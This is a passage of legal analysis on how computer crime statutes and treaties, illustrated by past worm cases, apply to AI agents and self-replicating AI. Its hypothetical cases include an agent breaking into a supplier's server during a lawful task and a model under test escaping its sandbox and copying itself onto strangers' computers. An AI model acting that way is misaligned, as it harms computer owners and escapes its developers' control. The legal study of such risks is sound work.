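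Lawyers are arguing over how this requirement applies to AI agents. In Johnson's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026), an article for the news site CyberScoop, the former Justice Department cybersecurity lawyer Leonard Bailey said he would not look to a CFAA charge under the present statute. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI governance, argued that after several break-ins a company can no longer claim not to know what its models can do. That is a good argument that the company is aware of the risk, but knowing that a model might break into some computer is different from knowing the facts of the access charged. Clauses (B) and (C) also require intentional access.

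The policy's knowledge rule does not cover clause (A), where the prosecutor must prove intent to cause damage anyway. The policy is also internal guidance, which gives defendants no rights in court.

### Why negligence alone is never enough

Every offence in § 1030(a) requires that the accused did something knowingly, intentionally, or with intent to defraud or extort. Clause (C) requires an intentional trespass but no fault about the damage, so purely accidental damage is enough if the trespass was intentional. Even gross carelessness is not enough without an intentional trespass. The Department of Justice describes the clause as "negligently" causing damage and loss, but the negligence concerns only what happens after the intentional entry.

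Two neighbouring offences don't require proof of damage, but both still require a person with the necessary intent. Section 1030(a)(2) covers obtaining information from a protected computer, and the Senate Judiciary Committee explained that merely reading it counts. Section 1030(a)(4) covers computer fraud, including the theft of more than $5,000 worth of computing time within a year. Congress added that rule in 1996 after hackers broke into Cray supercomputers to run password-cracking programs. An AI system running on a stranger's GPUs might use as much computing time, but a prosecutor would have to find a person who knowingly accessed the machines with intent to defraud. Under § 1030(a)(2), that person must have intended the access.

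The Act's civil clause, § 1030(g), lets some victims sue the violator for compensation, but Congress has limited its use against careless software makers. In *Shaw v. Toshiba* (1999), a federal court in Texas held that Toshiba had caused a "transmission" by shipping computers whose faulty software deleted data on floppy disks. Two years later Congress barred suits under § 1030(g) for the "negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware". If the stranger in Case 3 complains only that the developer designed its model carelessly, the developer could rely on this bar. The stranger could still sue under state negligence law, and prosecutors could still charge a developer who had intended the damage.

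## What later worm prosecutions treated as the criminal act

Morris never argued that he had not personally accessed the computers his worm infected. Prosecutors can largely avoid that argument under clause (A) of the present Act, because they only have to prove that the accused knowingly caused a transmission and intended it to do damage. In the best-known cases since *Morris*, they focused on the deliberate act that started the program and treated the resulting infections as the harm it caused.

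### How the defendants released their programs

David Smith released the Melissa virus in March 1999 by posting an infected Word document to an internet discussion group, with a message hinting that it contained passcodes for adult websites. When someone opened it, the virus emailed itself to the first 50 people in their Outlook address book. It infected more than a million personal computers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Creator of "Melissa" Computer Virus Pleads Guilty to State and Federal Charges* (1999). Each new infection required a victim to open a document, but this did not excuse Smith, who had written the message that tricked victims into opening it.

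In August 2003, Jeffrey Parson, an 18-year-old in Minnesota, modified the Blaster worm, which someone else had written, so that he could control some of the machines it infected. He then planted his version on about fifty computers he had already hijacked. It spread from there to more than 48,000 others and made them attack a Microsoft website, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Minnesota Man Sentenced to 18 Months in Prison* (2005).

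Sven Jaschan, a German teenager, released the Sasser worm in May 2004. It infected Windows computers through a software flaw, without any action by their users, and made them restart repeatedly. Samy Kamkar, a 19-year-old in Los Angeles, put code in his profile on the social network MySpace in October 2005. Anyone who viewed the profile unknowingly added him as a friend, and the code copied itself into the viewer's profile with the words "Samy is my hero".

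Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman built Mirai, a botnet (a network of infected machines controlled by someone other than their owners). Mirai took over more than 300,000 internet-connected devices, which the three used to attack internet infrastructure companies in 2016 (FCW, *Mirai botnet perpetrators plead guilty*, 2017).

The table also includes the ILOVEYOU virus of 2000 and NotPetya, a destructive program that Russian military officers allegedly released in 2017.

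| Program and accused | Charge | Outcome | Sentence | Claimed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melissa: David Smith | CFAA, spreading a virus with intent to cause damage; New Jersey computer-related theft | Guilty pleas, 1999 | 20 months in prison and a $5,000 fine on the federal charge | More than $80 million |
| ILOVEYOU: Onel de Guzman | Philippine charges of theft and credit card fraud | Charges dismissed, 2000 | None | Up to $10 billion |
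| Blaster variant: Jeffrey Parson | CFAA, intentional damage and attempted damage | Guilty plea | 18 months in prison | $1.2 million |
| Sasser: Sven Jaschan | German charges of computer sabotage and data manipulation | Conviction after a confession, 2005 | 21 months, suspended | About €130,000 documented |
| Samy: Samy Kamkar | California Penal Code § 502(c)(8) | Guilty plea to a felony | Three years' probation and 90 days' community service | Undisclosed restitution |
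| Mirai: Jha, White and Norman | Conspiracy to violate the CFAA | Guilty pleas, 2017 | Five years' probation and 2,500 hours' community service each | $127,000 in restitution |
| NotPetya: six Russian officers | Conspiracy, wire fraud and damaging protected computers, among others | Indictment, 2020 | None | Nearly $1 billion for three victims |

The loss figures are not comparable. Smith accepted the $80 million figure in his plea agreement, while the $1.2 million for Parson's worm was the prosecution's claim, according to Datamation's *Blaster-B Worm Author Gets 18 Months in Jail*. Sasser hit as many as 18 million computers, but German prosecutors could document only about €130,000 in damage. Many companies did not want to admit to security holes, according to DW's *Sasser Worm Maker Gets Light Sentence* (2005), and computer experts put the true cost in the millions.

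The sentences also do not follow the losses closely. The sentencing guidelines gave Smith a range of 46 to 57 months, but the judge sentenced him to 20 because Smith had helped with other investigations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Creator of Melissa Computer Virus Sentenced to 20 Months in Federal Prison* (2002). The judge in Parson's case considered Parson's age and history of mental illness. Parson also owed Microsoft $500,000, but the company agreed to accept 225 hours of community service instead, the Associated Press reported in *Teen hacker behind 'Blaster' worm won't have to pay $500,000 penalty* (2005).

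### One count for thousands of infections

Smith faced a single federal count for a virus that infected more than a million computers. A plea bargain can reduce the number of counts, but Parson faced only one on the day of his arrest. The complaint, as summarized in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Minneapolis, Minnesota 18 year old Arrested* (2003), alleged that he "knowingly developed and released" his variant and described the infected computers, then numbering at least 7,000, as the consequence. *Sasser Worm Creator Sentenced* (Sayer, 2005) reports that the German court convicted Jaschan on seven counts, also far fewer than the number of machines he had disrupted.

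These cases are good evidence of how prosecutors think but weak precedent. The convicted Americans all pleaded guilty and Jaschan made a full confession, so no court had to decide whether each infection was a separate crime.

Botnets complicate the pattern because their creators keep giving orders after release. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas*, the Mirai defendants admitted conspiring to violate the CFAA "in operating the Mirai Botnet". Their crime therefore continued for as long as they used the infected devices.

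Orders sent to infected computers after a worm's release can also help to prove intent. In August 2003 a 14-year-old released another worm that used the same flaw as Blaster and made infected computers log in to a chat channel the juvenile controlled. The juvenile then ordered them to attack Microsoft's main website, which went down for about four hours. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Juvenile Sentenced for Releasing Worm That Attacked Microsoft Web Site* (2005), the juvenile admitted causing damage intentionally but claimed in court to have acted out of curiosity, without expecting to do any harm. That claim might be believable if the juvenile had only released the worm, but it is hard to believe of someone who ordered an attack on a website.

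### Spread beyond what the author wanted

Kamkar wanted his code to spread but was surprised by how fast it did. Thirteen hours after releasing it, he had more than 2,500 new friends and another 6,400 requests, and the total soon passed a million. Computerworld's *Teen uses worm to boost popularity* (2005) quotes an interview in which he said it was obvious that the growth would be exponential, but "I just had no idea it would proliferate so quickly".

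Kamkar pleaded guilty under § 502(c)(8) of the California Penal Code, according to TechSpot's *MySpace speaks about Samy Kamkar's sentencing*. That offence covers knowingly introducing a "computer contaminant" into a computer, so the prosecutor did not have to show that Kamkar expected a million victims. A federal charge under clause (A) would have required intent to cause damage, which is harder to prove against a prankster. But "damage" includes impairing the integrity of data, and Kamkar did mean to alter other people's profiles, though he did not expect to alter so many.

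NotPetya raises a different problem because its damage reached people who were probably not the intended victims. In October 2020 a grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over NotPetya and several other hacking campaigns. One aim of the campaigns was to destabilize Ukraine, according to Lawfare. NotPetya first spread through Ukrainian accounting software but went on to damage companies around the world. Three victims alone lost nearly $1 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*.

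Suppose one of the officers came to trial and argued that he had meant to damage computers in Ukraine, not a hospital in Pennsylvania. The prosecutor could reply that clause (A) requires intent to damage "a protected computer", not any particular one. The prosecutor could also cite the long-standing doctrine of transferred intent, under which a man who shoots at one person and kills another is still guilty of murder. NotPetya was also built to destroy data on the machines it reached, wherever they were. These are strong arguments, but no court has tested them in this case because the officers live in Russia.

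Transferred intent would not help a prosecutor in Case 2, where a user gives an agent a lawful task and the agent breaks into another machine. The doctrine transfers criminal intent from the intended victim to the actual one, and the user had no criminal intent.

### Code that someone else releases or changes

The CFAA does not punish anyone merely for writing a worm. If someone else releases it, the writer is normally guilty only if they meant to help with the crime. Prosecutors have won convictions against sellers of malicious software on this basis. An Arkansas man received 33 months in prison for aiding and abetting computer intrusions, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Arkansas Man Sentenced to Prison for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware*. His customers had used his software to steal information and secretly switch on people's webcams.

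Someone who publishes a worm's code to help others learn to defend against it would be much harder to convict, even if a stranger then releases the worm. Jha's conduct falls somewhere between the two. In 2016 he posted Mirai's source code on a criminal forum, and other people used it to build their own botnets. But the conspiracy he admitted in Alaska concerned the botnet he and his partners ran.

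Prosecutors charged Parson for modifying an existing worm and releasing it himself, even though he had not written most of the code. The complaint counted only the computers infected by his variant, not those infected by the original Blaster. Whoever wrote the original would have had a good defense to any charge over Parson's version, because the law usually treats another person's free and deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation.

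A worm can also keep spreading long after the police have caught its author. Jaschan had written the Netsky email virus as well as Sasser. The police arrested him in May 2004, but versions of Netsky were still spreading when the court sentenced him in July 2005, according to Help Net Security's *Sasser Worm Writer Walks Free From Court*. Treating the release as the criminal act makes later infections part of the harm, and avoids the absurd result that Jaschan kept committing crimes after his arrest with no way to stop. But convicting the author does nothing about the remaining copies. Matwyshyn and Pell call this wider difficulty the "problem of contagion" and argue that the CFAA gives too little authority for the joint public and private action needed to stop attacks in progress.

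### Has anyone faced trial for an accidental release?

No prosecution for a purely accidental release appears to be on record. Morris released his worm on purpose, but its speed was an accident. The nearest case is ILOVEYOU, which began spreading on May 4, 2000, in an email attachment that looked like a love letter. It overwrote files, stole passwords and sent itself to everyone in the victim's Outlook contacts.

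Investigators traced the virus to an apartment in Manila and to Onel de Guzman, who had dropped out of a computer college after it rejected his thesis proposal for a program to steal internet passwords. At a news conference a week after the outbreak, de Guzman said he might have released the virus by mistake. His lawyer's defense was that de Guzman had not broken any Philippine law, according to Bickers (2000), in *Philippines*, a Voice of America report.

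The Philippines had no computer crime statute at the time, so investigators tried to use a 1998 law on the fraudulent use of credit cards, passwords and other "access devices". The justice department's chief counsel, Elmer Bautista, rejected this, writing that a hacker's intention "is not to defraud but to destroy files" (Los Angeles Times, *Philippine Law Not Applicable in 'Love Bug' Case, Official Rules*). That description fits poorly with a program that stole passwords. His stronger point was that the law did not mention hacking.

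Prosecutors eventually dismissed the access device charge, along with a theft charge for which they thought the evidence was too weak. President Joseph Estrada signed a computer crime law that June, but prosecutors could not apply it to what de Guzman had done in May, according to CBS News' *Love Bug Suspect Off The Hook*. The case therefore ended without a decision on whether an accident would have been a defense.

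Twenty years later de Guzman admitted that he had released the worm deliberately. The BBC's *Love Bug's creator tracked down to repair shop in Manila* reports that he first used it only on people in the Philippines, because he wanted passwords that worked locally. He then added the feature that spread it automatically, sent it to someone in Singapore and went out drinking. He maintained that he had not expected it to reach Europe or the United States. But he had chosen a subject line to tempt people anywhere in the world, so he must at least have seen that it could travel a long way.

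An accidental release would also be hard to prosecute in the United States today, because the damage offences require either intended damage or intentional unauthorised access.

### Old cases and unreleased code

These prosecutions give the government a good model for Case 1, where a person releases an AI-driven worm intending it to spread. Prosecutors can charge the release as one count and use the infected machines to prove the harm. The defendant's surprise at how far the worm spread is unlikely to be much of a defense. But if the defendant only wanted the AI to survive and multiply, intent to damage could be harder to prove than it was against Parson, whose worm attacked a website.

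In Case 4, where a copy that no one operates makes further copies, much depends on how the copying began. If someone deliberately released the first copy, Netsky is a useful comparison. The later copies add to the harm from that release, even if the person has lost control of them or is already in prison. The accused could still argue that the AI's own choices broke the chain of causation. The older cases do not settle that argument, because people wrote the methods of spreading into those programs.

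The older cases offer little help if the chain began with an ordinary request to an agent or with a developer's test, because no prosecutor in them had to show that starting a program for an innocent purpose was a crime. Kamkar expected exponential growth and de Guzman had added the spreading feature himself, so both knew that their programs would copy themselves. Investigators caught the earlier worm writers by working back to whoever had released the program, using a tip from America Online in Smith's case and a traced telephone line in de Guzman's. In Case 4, the same methods might lead to a person who had started an agent for an unrelated task.

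## The Budapest Convention and its requirement of intent

Onel de Guzman went unpunished for the ILOVEYOU worm because the Philippines had no computer crime law in May 2000. Negotiators in Strasbourg were then three years into drafting a treaty to close such gaps. The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), better known as the Budapest Convention, requires each country that joins to make certain acts crimes under its own law and to help other members investigate them. Prosecutors bring charges under national law rather than under the treaty itself. A French prosecutor, for example, charges a hacker under the French criminal code, which must meet the treaty's minimum standard.

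About 80 countries have joined the Budapest Convention, including the United States. In June 2026, the committee through which members oversee the treaty welcomed Papua New Guinea as a new member, according to the Council of Europe's *Report on the 34th Plenary of the Cybercrime Convention Committee* (2026). The treaty has also influenced countries that haven't joined. By December 2025, 134 countries had offences largely in line with it, according to CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*.

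### How the offences apply to a worm

The treaty does not mention worms. The committee explained why in a 2013 note on malware, reprinted in the Council of Europe's *T-CY Guidance Notes* (2019). Types of malware change, so a treaty that named the current ones would soon have become obsolete. The committee advised focusing on what malware is for and what it does.

Five articles matter most for self-propagating code. Articles 2 to 6 apply only to acts committed both "intentionally" and "without right", the treaty's counterpart to the CFAA's "without authorization". Article 11 also requires intent, but its "without right" requirement comes from the other articles.

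| Article | Act | Additional intent | What a country may add or leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, illegal access | Entering all or part of a computer system | None | May require a breach of security measures, a dishonest intent or a networked computer |
| 4, data interference | Damaging, deleting, deteriorating, altering or suppressing data | None | May require serious harm |
| 5, system interference | Seriously hindering a computer's functioning by sending or tampering with data | Intent to hinder seriously | Decides what counts as "serious" |
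| 6, misuse of devices | Making, selling, distributing or possessing a tool mainly meant for the offences above, or a password | Intent that the tool or password be used for such an offence | May opt out, except for selling or distributing passwords |
| 11, attempt and aiding | Helping with any of these offences, or attempting one under Article 4 or 5 | For aiding, intent that the offence be committed | May opt out of punishing attempts |

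Morris would probably have been guilty under laws based on Articles 2 and 4, because he meant to enter other people's computers and install his program there. But the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), a commentary that is not an authoritative interpretation, explains that an offender under Article 5 must intend to hinder the system seriously. Morris had tried to prevent that, so the treaty does not oblige any country to punish someone like him for the crashes, although the 1986 CFAA offence did punish such a person for them.

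Email viruses fit Article 4 better than Article 2. According to the Council of Europe, merely sending a message or file to a computer is not access, but putting a virus into a system is interference with data.

Article 4 may also be the easiest to apply to an AI system that copies itself to a stranger's machine, because nothing has to stop working unless the country requires serious harm. "Alteration" means changing existing data, and a running copy would normally do that, since installing and running software changes settings and logs. The committee takes the same view of botnets, writing that creating one "always alters" data. A defense lawyer could argue more strongly that nothing was altered if the copy was only a file of weights saved to an empty part of a disk.

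Unlike the CFAA, laws based on Article 6 can punish someone for building or possessing a worm before anyone releases it. The drafters debated whether to cover only tools with no lawful use, but thought this would make the offence nearly impossible to prove. They also rejected covering every tool that a criminal might use. They compromised by covering tools "designed or adapted primarily" for computer crime, which usually excludes tools with both lawful and criminal uses.

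The AI-driven worm in Case 1 would meet that test, and the person who built it to spread has the necessary intent. A general-purpose model normally would not meet it, even if the model is very good at breaking into computers, but a version retrained specifically for break-ins might. Even then, the treaty exempts tools made for authorized security testing, which should protect researchers such as Guan and colleagues.

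Aiding under Article 11 requires that both the helper and the person who commits the crime intend it. An internet provider whose network carries a worm is not guilty of aiding the worm's author unless it shares the author's intent, and the treaty does not require it to monitor traffic for worms. In Case 2, a user gives an agent a lawful task and the agent breaks into another machine. If the user committed no crime, the developer is not guilty of aiding the user.

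### What "without right" leaves open

The phrase "without right" has no fixed definition either. The Council of Europe explained that it can refer to a lack of authority under a statute, a court order, a contract or the owner's consent, and that ordinary legal defences also apply. A public website's owner implicitly consents to visits, and using a bot to retrieve information from the site is not automatically "without right". If the agent in Case 2 only reads prices on a supplier's public pages, there is probably no offence. That implied consent does not cover exploiting a flaw to get into the supplier's server.

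In Case 5, an AI system copies itself to computing capacity rented through a valid account. Article 2 is hard to apply because the owner has authorized the access. But given the mention of contracts, a country could decide that a customer who breaks the hosting company's terms has lost the right of access.

### Who decides what "intentionally" means

The drafters agreed to leave the exact meaning of "intentionally" to each country, according to the Council of Europe. Countries that adopt the same offence can therefore disagree about who is guilty of it.

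The user in Case 2 sends the agent to collect a supplier's prices after seeing it break into another company's server. The user does not want a second break-in, so they do not intend one under the American "conscious objective" test. German law has a broader concept of intent that includes *dolus eventualis*, in which a person sees that a result is possible and accepts it. A German prosecutor could argue that the user had accepted a second break-in for the sake of getting the work done. The user could reply that they had seriously trusted the agent to behave this time, which would make them careless at most. The treaty is compatible with either country's approach.

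The committee's guidance on proving intent is of limited help. In its botnet note, the committee predicts that intent "should be readily provable". That is reasonable for a botnet like Mirai, whose creators kept sending orders to the infected devices. In its malware note, the committee is more cautious and only tells officials to consider intent when they choose a charge. In both notes, it also lists "without right" among the treaty's intent standards, which confuses intent with lack of permission, since a person may enter a computer without permission and not know it.

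The committee concluded that the treaty covers current and future malware, "depending on what the malware actually does". This is convincing with regard to harm, because an AI system that breaks into a hospital's computers causes the same harm as a hacker who does so. But the offence also requires a person who meant to do it, and technology-neutral wording does not remove that requirement.

### When a company is liable

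Article 12 requires countries to make companies liable for these offences in two situations. Both depend on a crime by a natural person, meaning a human being.

In the first situation, the offence must be "committed for [the company's] benefit by any natural person" with a leading position in the company, using their authority to represent it, take decisions for it or exercise control within it. A director who orders staff to release a worm against a competitor would be a clear example.

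In the second situation, the company is liable because a senior manager's lack of supervision or control made it possible for "a natural person acting under its authority" to commit an offence for its benefit. The Council of Europe explained that supervision includes reasonable measures to prevent crimes by employees or agents, judged by factors such as the size of the business and the usual practices in its industry. "Agents" here means people who act for the company. An AI agent is not a natural person, so a failure to supervise it does not meet the condition, even though it may do work that an employee used to do.

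This largely decides Case 3, in which a model under test leaves its developer's environment and copies itself to a stranger's computer. If the director responsible had ignored two warnings about the seal and cancelled the overnight monitoring to save money, a court might well find a lack of supervision or control. But the staff did not intend the model to enter the stranger's computer, so unless national law treats their acceptance of the risk as intent, none of them committed illegal access or data interference. Without an offence by one of them, Article 12 does not require the country to hold the company liable.

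The result would change if an engineer saw the model breaking into the stranger's machine and deliberately gave it more computing power to see how far it would get. The engineer might be guilty of an offence, and the company could be liable for it because the monitoring had been cancelled. The prosecutor would still have to show that the engineer acted for the company's benefit. The company could argue that the break-in only harmed it, though test results are useful to a developer even when the test goes wrong.

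If no natural person committed an offence, any liability comes from national law. The treaty sets a minimum, so a country may punish recklessness or make a company liable without first finding a guilty employee. It may also impose fines through a regulator or let the stranger sue. Article 12 allows a company's liability to be criminal, civil or administrative, but all three types require an offence by a human being under the article.

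### The need for an offence in both countries

A country that criminalizes more than the treaty requires may find it hard to get help from abroad. Article 24 requires extradition for the treaty's offences only if both countries punish the offence with a maximum sentence of at least one year in prison, unless another arrangement between them sets a different threshold. Many countries also require dual criminality, meaning that the act is an offence in both countries, before they search for evidence or hand it over, and Article 25 generally lets them apply their own conditions.

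The two offences do not need the same name. Under Article 25, countries look at the underlying conduct, so one can call it sabotage and the other data interference. But suppose one country makes it a crime to let an AI system escape through recklessness, and asks a country that punishes only intentional break-ins to extradite the engineer from Case 3. The engineer would have the better argument against extradition, because the engineer's own conduct was running a badly sealed test, which is a crime only in the requesting country. That country could reply that breaking into a computer is a crime in both places, but the engineer did not break into anything.

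Under Article 29, one member can ask another to preserve stored data for at least 60 days, and the country that receives the request generally cannot insist on dual criminality. After an AI system has copied itself abroad, police could use this to save server logs before they know whether anyone released the system on purpose. But for offences outside the treaty, such as a new crime of reckless escape, a country that requires dual criminality for handing over data may reserve the right to refuse even to preserve it, if it has reason to believe that the requirement cannot be met later.

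### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

The UN General Assembly adopted a second global treaty, the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. Its definitions largely mirror those of the Budapest Convention, according to Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime*, and so do its main hacking offences. Article 7 covers illegal access, Article 9 interference with data, Article 10 interference with systems and Article 11 misuse of devices. All four require that the act be intentional and without right. Article 19 covers taking part in an offence and lets countries decide whether to punish attempts.

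The rule on companies is looser. Article 18 requires countries to make companies liable for participating in the treaty's offences, as far as their legal principles allow. It does not mention senior managers, benefit to the company or failures of supervision. This wording might be easier to apply in a country whose law can attribute intent to a company as a whole. But there must still be an offence for the company to participate in, so the treaty does not oblige countries to punish the developer in Case 3 for a purely accidental escape.

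Marotta and Madnick (2025), in *The UN cybercrime treaty and AI*, compared the treaty with more than 70 incidents from 2023 to 2025. They warned that autonomous AI challenges traditional ideas of criminal intent, which the treaty's offences still use.

Countries can sign the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime until December 31, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union decision on signing of United Nations Convention*, and the treaty takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. The European Parliament voted 497 to 91 in 2026 to approve the EU joining, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. At its June meeting, the Budapest Convention's committee stressed that countries should apply the two treaties consistently.

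### The committee's work on AI

The committee set up a working group on AI in December 2024. The Council of Europe's *Working group on artificial intelligence Terms of Reference* (2026) instructs it to study crimes committed "against and by means of AI systems" and whether current criminal law applies to them. "By means of" suggests a person using AI as a tool, as in Case 1, and doesn't easily describe a system that breaks in without being told to. But the terms also adopt a definition of AI that includes systems with different levels of autonomy, so the group can consider AI agents.

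In June 2026 the committee discussed a draft of the study, invited comments until July 10 and asked to receive the final version at its October meeting. It also welcomed a joint statement on AI-generated child abuse material. Its June decisions do not address AI agents that break into computers on their own.

The working group may recommend new guidance notes. A note could usefully explain when a person who starts an AI agent "intends" what the agent does, although each country could disagree. It could not extend the treaty's offences to careless acts, because notes are not binding and the treaty's text requires intent.

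## National and state laws that name or target self-replicating code

Some countries punish more than the Budapest Convention requires, and American states can go further than the CFAA. By 1994, six states had offences aimed at malicious code, according to *It's Virus Season Again, Has Your Computer Been Vaccinated*. Minnesota, for example, banned distributing a "destructive computer program", a term that covered programs that slow a computer down or produce another destructive program.

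Laws that target self-replicating code look promising for prosecuting AI-initiated replication because, if the program itself is illegal, a prosecutor might not have to show that a human broke into anything. California, Japan and China all define offences by the kind of code. The UK's main offence doesn't mention viruses, but it covers recklessness about damage even if the accused never accessed the computer concerned.

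### California's "computer contaminant"

Samy Kamkar's offence was knowingly introducing a "computer contaminant" into a computer, under section 502 of the California Penal Code. The definition in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024) covers any set of computer instructions "designed to modify, damage, destroy, record, or transmit information" without the permission of the information's owner. It expressly includes self-replicating viruses and worms that are also designed to do something like alter data or use up computer resources. A program that only copies itself around its author's own machines is therefore not a contaminant.

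Section 502's definition of a contaminant mentions only instructions, so it does not clearly cover the weights of an AI model, which are a file of numbers. The section defines a computer program more broadly, as instructions "and related data", which would easily cover weights together with the software that runs them. A prosecutor could argue that weights also fit the definition of a contaminant because the numbers determine what the computer does, much as instructions do. The question may not matter in practice, because a working copy also needs agent software, which does consist of instructions, and an agent that breaks into a computer normally writes commands to do it.

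The word "designed" is a bigger obstacle. The person in Case 1 designed an AI-driven worm to spread to other people's machines, but nobody designed the ordinary agent in Case 2 to do that. The prosecutor could point instead to the attack script that the agent wrote when it reached the supplier's server. The script's function was to get in without permission, and section 502 does not expressly require a human designer.

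Even then, somebody must have introduced the script knowingly, and the user in Case 2 did not know it existed. Section 502 does not define "introduces". In August 2016, the California Legislature (2016) amended a bill on ransomware, malicious software that locks a computer until the victim pays. Under the bill, a person is responsible for placing ransomware if that person places it directly or "directs or induces another person" to do so. An AI agent is not a person, so the second condition would not cover a user who orders an agent to plant ransomware. But a court could sensibly treat the agent as the user's tool and hold that the user placed the ransomware directly.

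Section 502 addresses the argument Morris gave up, that a worm's author does not personally access the computers it infects. Anyone who causes access from one jurisdiction to another "by any means" counts as having personally accessed the computer in both. The prosecutor must still prove knowledge.

A first offence that causes no "injury" is a misdemeanor punishable by up to a year in jail. Injury includes any alteration of a computer or its data caused by the access, so knowingly installing an AI system on a stranger's machine would probably risk a felony sentence.

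### Recklessness in the UK

Section 3 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to do something to a computer that the person knows is unauthorised, if they intend to impair the operation of a computer or program or are reckless about whether they will. Hindering access to data or making it unreliable also counts. The impairment can be temporary, and the accused does not need to have had a particular computer in mind. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison.

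Morris would probably be guilty under this section if he had been reckless about the crashes, since he knew he had no permission to install his worm on strangers' machines. In the best-known early British virus case, Christopher Pile pleaded guilty to writing and spreading the Pathogen and Queeg viruses and received 18 months in prison in 1995. Section 3 then covered unauthorised modification of computer material and required intent. Parliament added recklessness later, so Pile's case does not show how a court would treat someone who was merely reckless with a virus.

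Under section 3, doing an act includes "causing an act to be done". The section does not require another person to do the act, so a prosecutor in Case 2 could argue that the user caused the agent's break-in. It would be harder to prove that the user knew the act was unauthorised, as the section requires, because recklessness is enough only for the impairment. The user saw a risk that the agent would break into the supplier's server, but the only act they knew about was collecting prices.

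The staff in Case 3 have the same defence when their model first escapes. They lose that defence if they discover the model on a stranger's machine and send it further instructions, because they then know they are causing unauthorised acts. If they only fail to switch it off, they would be harder to charge, since the offence requires an act.

Section 3ZA, a more serious offence, applies if the unauthorised act causes serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security, or creates a significant risk of it. Disrupting health services or the water supply counts as damage to human welfare. The maximum sentence is 14 years, or life if the act caused or risked death, illness, injury or serious damage to national security. The act need not be the direct or main cause of the damage. This would help a prosecutor in Case 4, where several generations of copies may separate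 a person's act from the damage. But the accused must still have known that the act was unauthorised, and have intended the serious damage or been reckless about it.

Under section 3A, it is an offence to make a program intending it for computer misuse, or to supply one "believing that it is likely to be used" for that purpose. The section applies to any "article", which includes any program or data in electronic form, so it covers model weights. A developer who publishes a model's weights, believing that criminals will probably use them to break into computers, could be guilty under this section. But the likely use must be to commit or assist an offence under the Act. If the developer only believes that the model might break out by itself, there may be no such offence, because no person would be committing one.

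### Making malicious code in Japan

Japan enacted its virus offence in June 2011 to support the Budapest Convention, as The Next Web reported in *Japan enacts criminalization of computer virus creation* (2011). In the government's English text on Japanese Law Translation, Article 168-2 of the Penal Code punishes a person who, "without legitimate grounds", creates or provides a program that gives unauthorized commands, for the purpose of running it on someone else's computer. The commands must make the computer act against its user's intention or stop it from doing what the user intends. The text does not mention copying. The maximum penalty is three years in prison or a fine of 500,000 yen, and the same penalty applies to running the program on another person's computer. Article 168-3 punishes acquiring or storing such a program for that purpose.

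The leading case is about Coinhive, a script that did not replicate but used website visitors' processors to earn cryptocurrency without asking them. In 2017 the operator of a website about synthesized music installed it, and prosecutors charged the operator with storing an illegal program. The trial court acquitted the operator, the Tokyo High Court imposed a fine of 100,000 yen, and in January 2022 the Supreme Court of Japan restored the acquittal.

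The judges applied two tests. A program acts against the user's intention if it does something that users in general should not be expected to recognize, given factors such as its name and the explanations provided. Coinhive did so because the site did not mention the mining and few people had heard of the practice. But the commands are "unauthorized" only if the program is also socially unacceptable. The court found Coinhive socially acceptable because it slowed computers too little for visitors to notice, stopped when they left the page and was not very different from online advertising.

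An AI system that broke into a stranger's computer and stayed there would almost certainly fail the first test. If the copy used only a little spare processing power, its operator could cite Coinhive on the second test, but the comparison would be weak because visitors to the music site had at least chosen to open the page.

The purpose requirement is a better defense. An AI developer may well intend its software to run on other people's computers, but as a product that customers want. If an agent unexpectedly copies itself, it may be acting against its user's intention, and on a literal reading it could be an illegal program. The developer would still not have created or provided it for the purpose of running unauthorized commands.

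### China's rule on programs that can copy themselves

Article 286 of China's Criminal Law punishes anyone who "intentionally creates or spreads destructive programs such as the computer viruses", if this disrupts computers and has serious consequences. The sentence is up to five years in prison, or at least five if the consequences are especially serious, according to the translation in China Daily's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015). A court in Hubei province sentenced Li Jun to four years in 2007 for the Panda Burning Incense worm.

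China's highest court and top prosecution office later explained how to apply the offence in a document that DigiChina translated as *Interpretation Concerning Applicable Law in Handling Criminal Cases of Endangering Computer Information* (2011). Under their interpretation, destructive programs include those that can copy or spread themselves, in whole, in part or in altered form, and that destroy a computer's functions, data or applications. The words "in part" could be important for a system like Guan and colleagues' worm, which installed only its agent software on weaker machines.

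The same document makes serious consequences easier to prove when a destructive program copies itself. It is enough that making, providing or transmitting the program led to its spread, though the program must still have disrupted computers. For other destructive programs, prosecutors can prove serious consequences by showing, for example, that at least twenty computers were infected.

This makes China's offence the most interesting of the four for Case 3. Suppose the developer's own tests had shown that the model could copy itself and wreck other systems. A prosecutor could argue that the developer had knowingly created a program that met the definition, and that its escape had caused the serious consequences the offence requires. The developer would answer that it had created a general-purpose model, which is not a virus just because it could behave like one. When it is difficult to determine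 whether a program is destructive, judicial authorities must refer the question to a computer security department at the provincial level or higher, so officials outside the court could strongly influence the answer.

The developer also has a good argument about intent. Article 286 of the Criminal Law requires that the person created or spread the program intentionally. Under Article 15, a person who foresees harm but too readily believes it can be avoided is negligent, and negligence is a crime only where the law says so. Staff who trusted a badly sealed test environment fit that description of negligence fairly well, as does the user in Case 2 who trusted the agent to behave.

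### Researchers and harmless programs

Laws that define an offence by the type of code can apply to people who study dangerous programs or write harmless ones. *It's Virus Season Again* warned that protective software would fall behind virus writers if the law prohibited legitimate virus research. The note also opposed punishing people who spread a virus unknowingly. Some computer scientists at the time hoped to put viruses and worms to good use, and one offered an annual $1,000 prize for the most useful virus, which a security expert compared to rewarding the "best use for a handgun".

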